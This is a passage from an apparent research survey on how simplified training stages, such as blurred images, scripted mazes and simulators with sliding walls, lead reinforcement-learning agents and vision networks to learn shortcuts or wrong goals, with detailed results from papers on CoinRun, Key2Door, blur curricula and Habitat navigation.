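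Suau and colleagues tested this by putting a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slide from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct exit, even though the ice only forced them onto routes that were possible in the original maze. As training went on, their scores on the icy maze rose and then fell, while their scores on the ordinary maze stayed high. So the agents had learned to cope with a change of path and then lost the ability, and the training score didn't show the loss.

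The formal definition compares two expected rewards. Write Φ(s) for the part of the state s that the agent takes into account, which here is its location. The policy π confounds this simplified view if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same kind of mismatch appears in what happens next. The left side is the reward when the agent gets to a location by its own routine. On the right, *do* means that someone puts the agent there regardless of the signal. At the green exit, the left side is 1, because the routine leads there only after a green signal. The right side could be 1 or −1, and if both signals are equally likely it averages 0.

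The problem depends on how varied the agent's experience is. The agents that failed used PPO, which learns only from what the current policy has just done. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from a store of older experience, chose correctly even on the ice. When Suau and colleagues cut the store from 100,000 steps to 10,000, it no longer held the agents' early exploration, and the habit returned. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones prevented the habit in PPO agents in this maze but was not enough in a second game.

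This matters for stages that remove randomness to make a task easier, such as the first lava stage of Mirsky and colleagues. Random moves make a route harder to learn, but they also push the agent off its usual path, where a rule that depends on the routine stops working. Removing them could therefore encourage such habits, though nobody has tested this in the lava task.

### Why a rare failure may not count

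The second game, Key2Door, shows how this happens inside the training method. The agent has to pick up a key at the left end of a corridor and take it to a door at the right end. It can see its location and whether it has the key. In training it always starts near the key, so it usually has the key by the time it reaches the square next to the door. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculated that an agent moving at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits to that square, while an agent that makes the best move 90% of the time has it on 99.9%.

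Suau compared two ways of scoring an action during training. One uses the action value Q, here for the agent's current policy. The other uses the *advantage*, which subtracts the average value V of the situation as the agent sees it:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)).

Suppose that the agent takes only its location into account and ignores the key. The scores for moving right, toward the door, are then:

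| How often the agent makes the best move | Has the key next to the door | Q with key | Q without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If training uses Q, every visit with the key strengthens "move right here" by the full amount, and a visit without the key doesn't weaken it. If training uses the advantage, another routine success hardly strengthens the habit, while a rare failure weakens it by almost the full amount. In the experiments, agents trained on advantages also did well when they started next to the door without the key, while agents trained on Q did badly.

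This seems to conflict with the earlier results, since PPO failed even though it normally uses advantages. Suau traced the failure to a step in most versions of PPO that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which cancels the effect. With the rescaling, the agents failed the Key2Door test again. Two designers could therefore use the same stage and get agents with different habits because of a default setting in their software. The experiments covered only three tiny grid worlds, and Suau draws no conclusions about larger tasks.

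### How rare is too rare

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general result about rare failures. They consider an agent with a true goal, such as reaching a piece of cheese, and a *proxy goal* that usually coincides with it, such as reaching the corner where the cheese normally is. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount C.

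Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with total reward scaled to run from 0 to 1. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so suppose that it stops at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. The theorem is that if

α ≤ ε,

then at least one of these acceptable policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls short on the true goal there by more than βC.

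A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 point on each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance ε.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 training mazes, and reaching it earns 1 point. One agent always goes to the corner. Another looks for the cheese but gets lost in 2% of mazes. In deployment, the cheese is somewhere else 90% of the time.

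| Agent | Training, cheese moved in 1% of mazes | Training, cheese moved in 10% of mazes | Deployment, cheese moved in 90% of mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Looks for the cheese, gets lost in 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When the cheese moves in only 1% of training mazes, the agent with the wrong goal gets the higher score. The order reverses once the cheese moves in more than 2%, because following the wrong goal then costs more than getting lost. (This assumes that the first agent never comes across the cheese by accident. If it usually did, even 10% of such mazes might cost it very little.)

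Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games. They drew training levels at random from a fixed mix and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They also cite the earlier CoinRun result and count 2% as enough to prevent the failure there.

| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed to avoid the failure |
|---|---|---|
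| CoinRun | Move right | 2% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

No single percentage is therefore safe. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish game, the only game for which such a test is reported. In most cases, choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score worked better than choosing levels at random.

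The theorem shows only that training can end with the wrong goal. A rough calculation from Armstrong and colleagues' figures illustrates how this differs from what happens in practice. With the coin in a random place, the standard agent got it 59% of the time. The best possible rate is between 72%, which another agent achieved, and 100%. The standard agent therefore loses between 0.13 and 0.41 points per random-coin level by running past the coin. If only 2% of training levels have random coins, the average loss across all levels is less than 0.01 points. An agent could easily have kept the habit despite such a small loss, but most of the failures disappeared. This may be because the coin is easy to see and follow once the agent has any reason to do so.

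### Missing situations and invisible ones

A stand-in stage can remove every situation that distinguishes the shortcut from the intended rule without the designer noticing. Always putting the coin at the end is a natural way to make CoinRun easier, but it also teaches the agent to ignore the coin. The pawns-only game of Quick Chess likewise hides the danger of rushing the pawns. In both cases the shortcut can score as well as the intended rule, so the designer can't detect it from the score.

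Some stand-ins give the learner wrong feedback, which Shah and colleagues distinguish from incomplete feedback that fits more than one goal. CoinRun's feedback is incomplete, and moving the coin in a few levels can fix it. The painted Sokoban box gives wrong feedback, so adding more painted boxes would only reinforce the mistake. The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, so its percentages don't apply to stages where the reward is wrong.

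A reduced-fidelity stage keeps the distinguishing situations and their rewards, but it may hide them from the learner. Suppose a designer shrinks the CoinRun images until the coin is too small to see and places it at random in 10% of levels. If an agent that always runs right hits half of those coins by accident, it earns an average of 0.95 points per level instead of 1. The score reflects the missed coins, unlike in the stand-in stage. But the agent can't tell which levels require a different route, so running right is still its best policy unless searching every level earns more.

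Ordinary image processing can hide a goal this way. In the original maze experiments, software shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent saw it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. In their mazes, they redrew the objects so that both stayed visible, and agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the lost detail doesn't explain that preference.

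Removing detail can also take away a shortcut, as blurring the camera images did for the robot arms in *FACTR*. This works when the shortcut relies on the detail more than the intended behavior does. In CoinRun, an agent needs a fairly sharp picture to find a coin but hardly any picture to keep moving right, so blurring the images would probably hide the coin and leave the shortcut in place.

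## What starting with blurred or low-resolution images teaches

Image recognition offers the clearest examples of stages that only lower fidelity, because the network's task is to name the object in a picture, and blurring the picture doesn't change the correct name. Many researchers have trained networks on blurred pictures first and sharp ones later, often hoping to stop the networks from relying on texture instead of shape.

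### What blur removes

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation σ, measured in pixels, sets the strength of the blur. A picture can be broken down into wave patterns, from broad to fine. A pattern that repeats every 16 pixels has a period of 16 and a frequency f of 1/16. Blur multiplies the contrast of each pattern by

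exp(−2π²σ²f²).

With σ = 2 and a period of 4 pixels, f is 0.25 and the exponent is about −4.9, so the blur preserves only about 0.7% of the contrast.

| Period of the pattern | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 29% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 16 pixels | 93% | 73% | 29% |
| 32 pixels | 98% | 93% | 73% |

How much a blur weakens a pattern depends only on the ratio of σ to the pattern's period, so the same blur is much more severe on a small picture. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of ten kinds of object, are 32 pixels wide, and σ = 2 leaves little of them except the general layout. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the same blur still leaves patterns that repeat 14 times from side to side.

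Blur blocks shortcuts that depend on textures such as fur, bark and wrinkled skin, because these consist largely of fine patterns. But it keeps nearly all of a background color, which covers most of the picture and so has a spatial frequency close to 0. If a network recognizes cows by the grass behind them, blur removes the blades but keeps the green, and it makes the cow's outline harder to see.

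### An idea from infant vision

Newborns see poorly, and their sight sharpens over months and years. Children who are born with cataracts and have surgery later skip this stage. They gain fairly sharp sight at once but often have lasting trouble recognizing faces. Pawan Sinha, a vision scientist at MIT, suspected that the early blur teaches something useful.

Sinha and colleagues trained networks to recognize faces, according to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018). Networks that saw blurred faces first and sharp ones later did best. Those that saw the same pictures in the opposite order did poorly, and those that saw only sharp faces did worse still. Blur made the units in the network respond to larger areas of the picture, and this helpful effect lasted after the pictures became sharp.

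In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) trained networks to recognize more than 500 kinds of everyday object. The pictures were blurred at first, with σ = 5, and the blur disappeared over the first 50 *epochs*, or passes through the training pictures. Starting with blur made the networks more accurate when the pictures were in grayscale, but made almost no difference when they were in color.

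Jinsi and colleagues suggest that networks with access to color rely partly on it and so depend less on shape. This fits the calculation above, since color survives blur. But it doesn't show that color was a shortcut in their pictures, because the networks trained in color were also more accurate overall, and color does help identify many objects.

### A curriculum that sharpens the picture

Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, blurred the images during the first fifth of training. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for 13 epochs at a blur of σ = 2, then 27 mostly at σ = 1, then 160 mostly on sharp images. They compared it with a network trained only on sharp images, using test sets that included the ordinary images and versions with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, snow and fog, at five levels of severity.

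| Network and pictures | Error on ordinary pictures: standard training | Blur first | Error on damaged pictures: standard training | Blur first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-Conv, CIFAR-10 | 6.13% | 6.77% | 31.19% | 27.83% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.24% | 6.92% | 25.03% | 18.78% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 6.55% | 10.37% | 28.67% | 20.37% |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 7.07% | 7.66% | 17.00% | 16.39% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 10.96% | 15.98% | 51.86% | 49.03% |

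Every network made fewer errors on damaged pictures and more on ordinary ones. ResNet-56 improved the most on damaged pictures, by 8.30 percentage points, but its error on ordinary pictures rose by more than half. Some of the damage in the test resembles the training because it includes other kinds of blur, such as blur from a badly focused lens. The networks did worse than usual when the test pictures had altered brightness or contrast.

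### Does the network come to rely on shape?

A network can cope better with snow and fog and still go by texture. To find out which cue a network follows, researchers use *cue-conflict* pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The *shape bias* is

shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Adults score about 0.96, and standard networks usually score between 0.2 and 0.4.

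Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) came close to the human score in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They combined measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 into a training schedule in which pictures gradually became sharper, gained color and showed fainter contrasts. On a collection of 1.5 million pictures, a network with standard training had a shape bias of 0.34 and named 63.0% of ordinary pictures correctly. One version of the schedule raised the shape bias to 0.70 and the accuracy to 65.0%. An intermediate version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the strongest version reached 0.90.

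Blur contributed little to the shape bias. Lu and colleagues tested the changes separately and in combination. Blur alone gave a shape bias of 0.41, and blur with reduced color gave 0.44. The contrast change alone gave 0.73, and all three together gave 0.85. Each figure comes from a single network. The contrast change breaks a picture into wave patterns and deletes the weak ones, whether broad or fine. Those mostly carry texture, while the strong patterns that remain mostly carry the outlines of objects. Blur deletes fine patterns however strong they are, so it removes sharp outlines and keeps faint, broad texture.

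The order of the stages also mattered, since networks that saw the same degraded pictures in a shuffled order ended with a lower shape bias. But human sensitivity to contrast matures slowly, so mild degradation probably continued well into training. This makes the experiment a weaker test of persistence than one that ends with a long stage of normal pictures.

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a test of that kind in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. They trained networks without labels on videos from a camera on a child's head. For the first 30% of training, the frames went from blurred to sharp and from nearly grey to full color. The other 70% used a standard method. Throughout training, the networks also learned to treat neighboring frames as similar. A comparison group had the same two phases but saw the early frames in random order. In this table, SimCLR and DINO are methods of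 learning from unlabeled images, and ResNet and ViT are types of network.

| Method and network | Shape bias: ordered early stages | Shuffled early stages | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ViT | 29.1% | 21.1% | 19.8% |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 45.1% | 34.2% | 41.1% |
| DINO, ViT | 19.2% | 10.1% | 19.1% |
| DINO, ResNet | 24.0% | 21.7% | 19.3% |

Networks trained with ordered stages beat those trained with shuffled stages every time, but their advantage over standard training ranged from 9 points to almost nothing. On black silhouettes, which have no texture, the networks with ordered stages did better than standard ones in one case, the same in two and worse in one. These results support a weaker claim than Cai and colleagues' conclusion that early visual experience produces a strong preference for shape, especially since these tests used only three kinds of object.

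Blur on its own also did little in a separate experiment on gradual sharpening. The pictures contributed most when they combined several changes: in networks trained on videos of single objects, the blur schedule gave a corruption error of 86.9% and the full combination gave 72.0%. (This measure compares errors with a reference network, so the figures don't match those of Raj and colleagues.)

### When blur does permanent damage

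If blur lasts too long, a network may never learn to use fine detail. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) shrank CIFAR-10 pictures to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged them again, which destroyed the small details. After a set number of epochs, they switched to the original pictures and trained for 160 more, so every network had the same amount of training on sharp pictures. If the switch came after epoch 40 to 60, the final error was much higher than normal, up to three times as high.

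Animals have similar *critical periods*. A kitten with one eye covered during its first months never gains normal sight in that eye. In the networks, 40 epochs of blurred images did the most harm around epoch 30, when learning was fastest, and little or none later in training.

To explain this, Achille and colleagues measured how much a network's answers depend on its connections. They used the trace of the Fisher information matrix,

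tr(F) = E‖∇_w log p_w(y | x)‖².

Here p_w(y | x) is the probability that a network with connection strengths w gives the answer y to picture x. The gradient ∇_w measures how much that probability changes when w changes slightly, and E is an average over pictures and answers. The total rose quickly early in training and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. After the fall, the network could no longer move much of its processing from one layer to another. If it had seen only blurred pictures until then, its middle layers, which normally handle medium-sized detail, stayed underdeveloped. Its first layer had learned only smooth patterns and didn't learn fine ones afterward.

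Some early stages much stranger than blur did no lasting harm. One network started with upside-down pictures, and another with swapped labels, so that it learned to call one kind of object by another's name. Both soon recovered once the pictures and labels were correct. Starting with random noise instead of pictures did some damage, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that noise teaches the network nothing about real pictures, while blur wrongly teaches it that they have no fine structure.

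Training on swapped labels is an extreme case of replacing the environment, because it rewards wrong answers. Yet it had a smaller lasting effect than training on blurred images with correct labels. This is probably because every picture in the next stage contradicted the false labels, and the network could fix the problem by changing its last layer. To recover from blur, it had to rebuild layers near the beginning. The lasting effect of blur was a missing skill rather than a shortcut, but a network that can't use fine detail has to rely on coarse cues, including misleading ones.

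Blur can also leave an imbalance in how a network uses its inputs. In *FACTR*, blurred camera images led robot policies to attend to force. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes a risk of this approach in a network with two equally informative input pathways, one of which received blurred pictures early in training. If the blur lasted long enough, the network never learned to combine the pathways as well as a normally trained network, even after extensive later training with sharp pictures in both. The effect was strongest in deep networks.

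Raj and colleagues argue that the critical-period theory is incomplete, because a short period of gradually decreasing blur makes networks more robust and only slightly less accurate. Their results are compatible with the older ones. They kept the blur to 40 epochs, within the range that Achille and colleagues found fairly safe, and still saw error on undamaged images rise in every network. When they extended the blur to 40% of training, ResNet-18's error on undamaged images rose to 9.02%, while its error on damaged images fell only slightly further. The main disagreement is over whether the robustness is worth the lost accuracy.

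### When the early lesson fades

Short periods of blur have the opposite problem, which is that the network may forget what it learned. When Raj and colleagues switched from blurred to sharp pictures, the network became much worse on blurred ones. Researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting* when new training overwrites what a network learned before.

Their remedy is *blur replay*, which keeps bringing back the earlier levels of blur. In each stage, the chance that a picture gets a particular level depends on how many epochs the schedule assigns to that level:

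p_j = n_j / (n_1 + ... + n_k),

where n_j is the number of epochs for level j, and k is the current stage. In the last stage on CIFAR-10, 13/200 of the pictures, or 6.5%, have the strongest blur, 13.5% have the milder blur and 80% are sharp. Over the whole run, about 36% of the pictures are therefore blurred, although the schedule calls only the first 20% of training blurred. The network never fully leaves the early stages.

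Several comparisons suggest that the replay matters more than the early start:

| Training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Error on ordinary pictures | Error on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures only | 5.43% | 24.60% |
| Blur first, with replay | 6.63% | 17.58% |
| Strong blur for 20 epochs, then only sharp pictures | 20.21% | 23.52% |
| 20% of pictures blurred throughout | 6.18% | 18.02% |

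Without replay, nearly all the extra robustness disappeared. Blurring a random fifth of the pictures throughout training, with no curriculum, gave almost the same robustness as the full method and better accuracy on ordinary pictures. The 0.44-point difference on damaged pictures is smaller than the gap between the two results the paper reports for its own method on this network (17.58% and 18.78%).

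The version without replay also did surprisingly badly on ordinary sharp pictures. Raj and colleagues blame forgetting, but this doesn't fit well, since the network trained on sharp pictures for its last 180 epochs. That version also skipped the milder blur, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay.

*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida, 2023) reports the same weakness in blur-first training, in networks trained on 16 kinds of object. For one group, the blur fell from σ = 4 to nothing over 40 epochs, and 20 epochs of sharp pictures followed. These networks were hardly better at recognizing blurred objects than networks trained only on sharp pictures. Networks trained with half the pictures blurred throughout recognized blurred objects about as well as people did. Changing the length of training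 and the learning rate didn't remove the weakness of the blur-first method.

Neither method made the networks rely on shape as people do. Mixing raised the shape bias slightly, and starting with blur raised it even less. The networks also did no better when grey squares covered parts of the object, a test that people pass by using the overall shape. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, used a stronger mixture, with five blur levels from σ = 0 to σ = 8 in equal shares throughout training. This raised the shape bias markedly across eight types of network, though still not to the human level. A mixture with mostly sharp pictures had a small effect.

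The brain becomes less adaptable with age, which might protect early lessons from later ones. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025), in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, imitated this by reducing the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the network. They trained networks for 50 epochs on pictures blurred at σ = 4 and then for 50 epochs on sharp ones. Reducing the learning rate after the first 50 epochs improved accuracy on blurred pictures by at most 6 percentage points. Networks trained in the opposite order also improved slightly, so some of the gain did not come from protecting early lessons. Switching gradually instead of abruptly made little difference.

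Networks that began in grayscale retained more of what they learned and coped well with later changes of color. Vogelsang and colleagues note that early blur has more lasting benefits for recognizing faces than for recognizing other objects, so the earlier success with faces isn't a reliable guide to other tasks.

The final stage can even reverse the early preference. *FastDINOv2* (2025) used a curriculum that began with coarse detail and reported that the trained network relied more on fine detail than a network with standard training. It was better at handling fog and changes in brightness, which mainly disturb broad patterns. (A caption in the same paper describes the curriculum's effect as a preference for coarse detail, so the direction is uncertain.)

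A preference for shape might fade because shape and texture nearly always point to the same answer in ordinary sharp photographs. Once texture is visible again, few training images penalize a network for using it as a shortcut, and texture is easier for standard networks to use than shape.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Most of these experiments can't show directly whether blur prevents shortcuts, because nobody put a known shortcut in the training pictures. Achille et al. and Jinsi et al. measured accuracy, and Raj et al. measured accuracy and robustness. Cue-conflict tests come closer to measuring shortcuts, but their results can be misleading. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that training against tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pictures raised the usual shape score more than methods designed to teach shape did. On a revised set of test pictures,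 the same training produced no significant change in preference.

Lu and colleagues found a similar problem with networks trained on pictures repainted in random artistic styles. These networks have a high shape bias, but they recognized a shape formed by the parts of a natural scene in only 14% of cases, compared with 36% for a network trained on the strongest version of the infant schedule. That network named the background scene instead of the shape in 20% of cases, compared with about 60% for other networks. This suggests that the schedule reduced reliance on backgrounds too, although blur may have contributed little, since the schedule also changed contrast and color.

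Blur can create a new shortcut if only some kinds of object appear blurred in training. Yoshihara and colleagues trained a network on blurred and sharp pictures of eight kinds of object and only sharp pictures of eight others. It recognized 87% of blurred pictures from the first group and 5% from the second, slightly less than the 6.25% expected from guessing. The network may have learned to use blur itself as a clue, since every blurred picture in training showed one of the first eight kinds. When only one kind of object lacked blurred training pictures, the network recognized 19% of the blurred pictures of that kind.

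In other tasks, the coarse part of the image is the shortcut. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examined tasks where fine texture is the proper cue, such as classifying images of colorectal tissue. Networks in these tasks relied on broad patterns that stopped working when the images changed. DINOv2, a large model pretrained on a wide range of images, had the same weakness to a lesser degree. The problem did not appear with images of galaxies or satellite images of land. In the tissue task, an early blurred stage would hide the proper cue and train the network to use the shortcut.

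*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) did plant a shortcut. The pictures showed four shapes with four textures, and the network had to name the shape. In training, each shape usually came with its own texture, so a network could do well by looking only at texture. The test then paired shapes with the wrong textures. The experiment compared several kinds of first stage, using a small convolutional network and a small transformer.

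| Network and first stage | Names the shape correctly when texture conflicts | Follows the texture instead |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, normal training | 5.6% | 87.9% |
| Convolutional, random textures first | 81.2% | 10.2% |
| Transformer, normal training | 3.8% | 93.7% |
| Transformer, mixed structural pictures first | 64.3% | 12.8% |

The structural pictures included silhouettes and edges. Another first stage, which degraded the pictures but left the link between texture and shape intact, worked less well than the stages that weakened that link. The random textures lowered the convolutional network's accuracy only slightly on pictures where shape and texture matched, from 89.4% to 87.7%.

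Of the two stages that worked well, the silhouettes only removed detail. The random textures changed the objects in the pictures, which makes that stage more like a stand-in. Both stages kept the network from using texture to get the right answer. Blur does this only if it makes the textures indistinguishable while leaving the shapes clear.

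## Simplified physics in robot simulators

Blurring a picture changes only a network's input, but simplifying a robot simulator can also change which actions succeed, because the simulator computes the result of each action. Researchers often move a policy from the simulator to a robot with no further training. Such tests can reveal shortcuts that the policy learned from simplified physics, but not whether a later training stage would have removed them.

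In *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), Mouret, Koos and Doncieux used a simulator to search for a fast gait for a small four-legged robot. Two numbers determined each gait, and its score was the distance covered in 10 seconds. The best gaits from ten searches covered 1,294 mm on average in the simulator but only 411 mm on the robot. The simulator predicted foot slips poorly, and the score did not penalize gaits that benefited from these errors.

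Mouret and colleagues then tested 5,500 gaits in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot. Fast gaits formed four separate groups in the simulator but only one important group on the robot. The two sets of fast gaits overlapped, and many gaits in the overlap covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot. The simulator was therefore accurate enough to find a good gait, but it was often wrong about the gaits it scored highest.

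### Sliding along walls

The best-known physics shortcut comes from Habitat, a simulator in which agents learn to navigate 3D scans of real buildings. The agent receives a goal's coordinates, sees through a camera, and can step forward 25 cm, turn or stop. When the agent stepped into a wall, Habitat slid it along the wall instead of stopping it. Many simulators and game engines do this because it makes movement smoother for human players.

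Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that agents had learned to exploit the sliding. They cut corners by running into obstacles and slipping around them. The usual score for this task made the trick more profitable. It combines success with the length of the path:

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i).

N is the number of runs, S_i is 1 if the agent reaches the goal in run i and 0 otherwise, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest route, and p_i is the length of the agent's path. An agent that reaches the goal in 10 m when the shortest route is 8 m scores 0.8. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from the agent's old position to its new one, so when an agent slid around a corner, the measured path went through the wall.

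A real robot with a bump sensor stops when it touches something. Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory and built a virtual copy of it to find out how well simulated scores predicted real ones. They ran nine agents with different sensors and training settings on the same 15 routes in both places, three times each. The 405 runs on the robot took about 40 hours.

They summarized the results with the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between two lists of scores:

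SRCC = Σ(s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √[Σ(s_i − s̄)² · Σ(r_i − r̄)²].

Here s_i is agent i's score in the simulator, r_i is its score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages. A value of 1 means the robot scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones. A value near 0 means the simulator is little help in choosing between agents.

| Simulator used for testing | Correlation for success | Correlation for SPL | Pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL |
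|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Sliding off | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

Both rows use the same agents and robot runs, so the improvement came entirely from changing the simulated test. The correlation of 0.18 is low partly because all but one of the agents nearly always succeeded when they could slide, which left little variation to compare. Kadian and colleagues picked the best setting by trying combinations of sliding and motor noise on these same nine agents, so the correlation might be lower for new agents.

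A low correlation doesn't show how much harm the shortcut did. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their own figures are milder. Only three of the nine agents had trained with sliding on. These are the average SPL scores for each group, calculated from the paper's results:

| Training | Real robot in the laboratory | Simulated homes and offices, sliding on | Simulated homes and offices, sliding off |
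|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding (3 agents) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Without sliding (6 agents) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

On the robot, the agents that had trained with sliding did slightly better than the others. The groups also differed in motor noise during training, so sliding may not explain the difference. The laboratory contained only some large cardboard boxes, so the habit of relying on sliding may rarely have affected performance there. In the simulated homes and offices, which had furniture, turning sliding off lowered these agents' scores by 44% and the other agents' scores by 27%.

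Sliding is still a problem in more recent work. In *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three models that follow written directions through a building. They ran each model on the same routes and changed only what happened on contact.

| Model | Success, sliding allowed | Success, sliding blocked | Steps with contact, sliding allowed | Steps with contact, sliding blocked |
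|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN | 57.1% | 30.3% | 22.6% | 67.9% |
| JanusVLN | 58.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 77.6% |
| DualVLN | 65.3% | 51.5% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

The models may simply never have learned to keep away from walls, because touching one hindered them so little, rather than having learned to slide on purpose. Contact probably rises so sharply when sliding is blocked because a model that gets stuck keeps pushing against the same wall. After added training that penalized contact, DualVLN reached the goal without touching anything in 41 of 60 trials on a real four-legged robot, up from 33.

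### When less physics worked better

Truong and colleagues compared two settings. The simpler one moved a four-legged robot without simulating its legs. It kept the robot in place if a move would have caused a collision, so a policy could gain nothing by touching a wall.

The real-world test used Boston Dynamics' Spot robot in a furnished office lobby. Three policies of each type attempted the same five routes. Some of the policies with simulated legs were trained in Habitat and some in iGibson, another simulator of building interiors.

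| Training | Success on the robot | Commands per run | Times within 20 cm of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legs, Habitat | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Simulated legs, Habitat | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| Simulated legs, iGibson | About two thirds | 76.8 | 12.9 |

(A caption in the same paper gives a range of 20–60% for policies trained with legs.)

Truong and colleagues think the policies trained with legs had overfitted, or adapted too closely to the simulator's details. The simulated robot could become unstable at high speed, while the real one did not. On the real robot, these policies usually commanded low speeds and often got stuck near obstacles. They also transferred badly between simulators. For a smaller robot, policies trained with legs in Habitat succeeded in 49.8% of runs there but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both use the same physics engine.

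The policies also received very different amounts of training. The simulator ran much faster when it didn't simulate legs, so a policy could take 500 million training steps in three days, compared with 50 million in seven days with legs.

Lack of practice probably explains much of the difference. In simulation, the policies trained without legs usually scored higher even when the test included legs. With one exception, they did so even when the test used the leg controller that the other policies had trained with. Overfitting to that controller should have helped those other policies, so their lower scores suggest that they had learned less about finding their way. Overfitting also fits the iGibson policies' results poorly, because they succeeded in only 20% of runs in a virtual copy of the lobby but in about two thirds on the robot. Truong and colleagues did not report a robot test of policies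 with equal amounts of practice, which would be needed to separate the two causes.

The advantage of leaving out the legs also depended on Spot's built-in controller, which turns speed and direction commands into steps, so the policy didn't have to know how to walk. Truong and colleagues say that learning to walk or handle objects dexterously still requires detailed physics. A little realism helped even for navigation. They measured how Spot's actual speed differed from the commanded speed and added similar errors to the training. Success stayed at 100%, while SPL rose from 0.83 to as much as 0.89.

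Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* that leaving simulated walking out of the training data worsened performance, though they tested this only in simulation. They trained models to guide a humanoid robot by written directions, using data recorded with or without simulated walking. When the test included walking, models trained with it succeeded on 18.8% of routes in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 13.5% for models trained without it. The robot also fell less often with the models trained on walking, in 18.6% of runs compared with 25.7%. These models learned from recorded data, so a faster simulator probably gave them no extra practice.

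### Rendering and physics for robot arms

A policy that controls an arm deals with physics much more directly than one that chooses a walking direction. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* studied vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. These models set the arm's joint angles directly. They learned each task from 100 simulated demonstrations, and each version then made 1,560 attempts on a real robot.

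The standard version used ordinary physics and high-quality ray tracing, which calculates how light travels through a scene. The medium version used a form of ray tracing that needs less computation, and the low version used none. Another version kept the high-quality ray tracing but distorted the physics, cutting gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s² and friction from 0.5 to 0.001, and making objects bouncier. The success rates below combine the paper's counts across changes in background, lighting, objects and clutter.

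| Task | Standard | Medium rendering | Low rendering | Distorted physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 50% | 46% | 13% | 40% |
| Put a cup on a coaster | 41% | 23% | 15% | 36% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 12% | 8% | 0% | 3% |
| Stack two bowls | 63% | 55% | 42% | 59% |
| Pick up two bottles | 24% | 19% | 6% | 12% |
| All attempts | 38% | 29% | 15% | 31% |

The paper calls the gain beyond medium rendering marginal, but it comes to 9 percentage points here, mostly because of the cup task.

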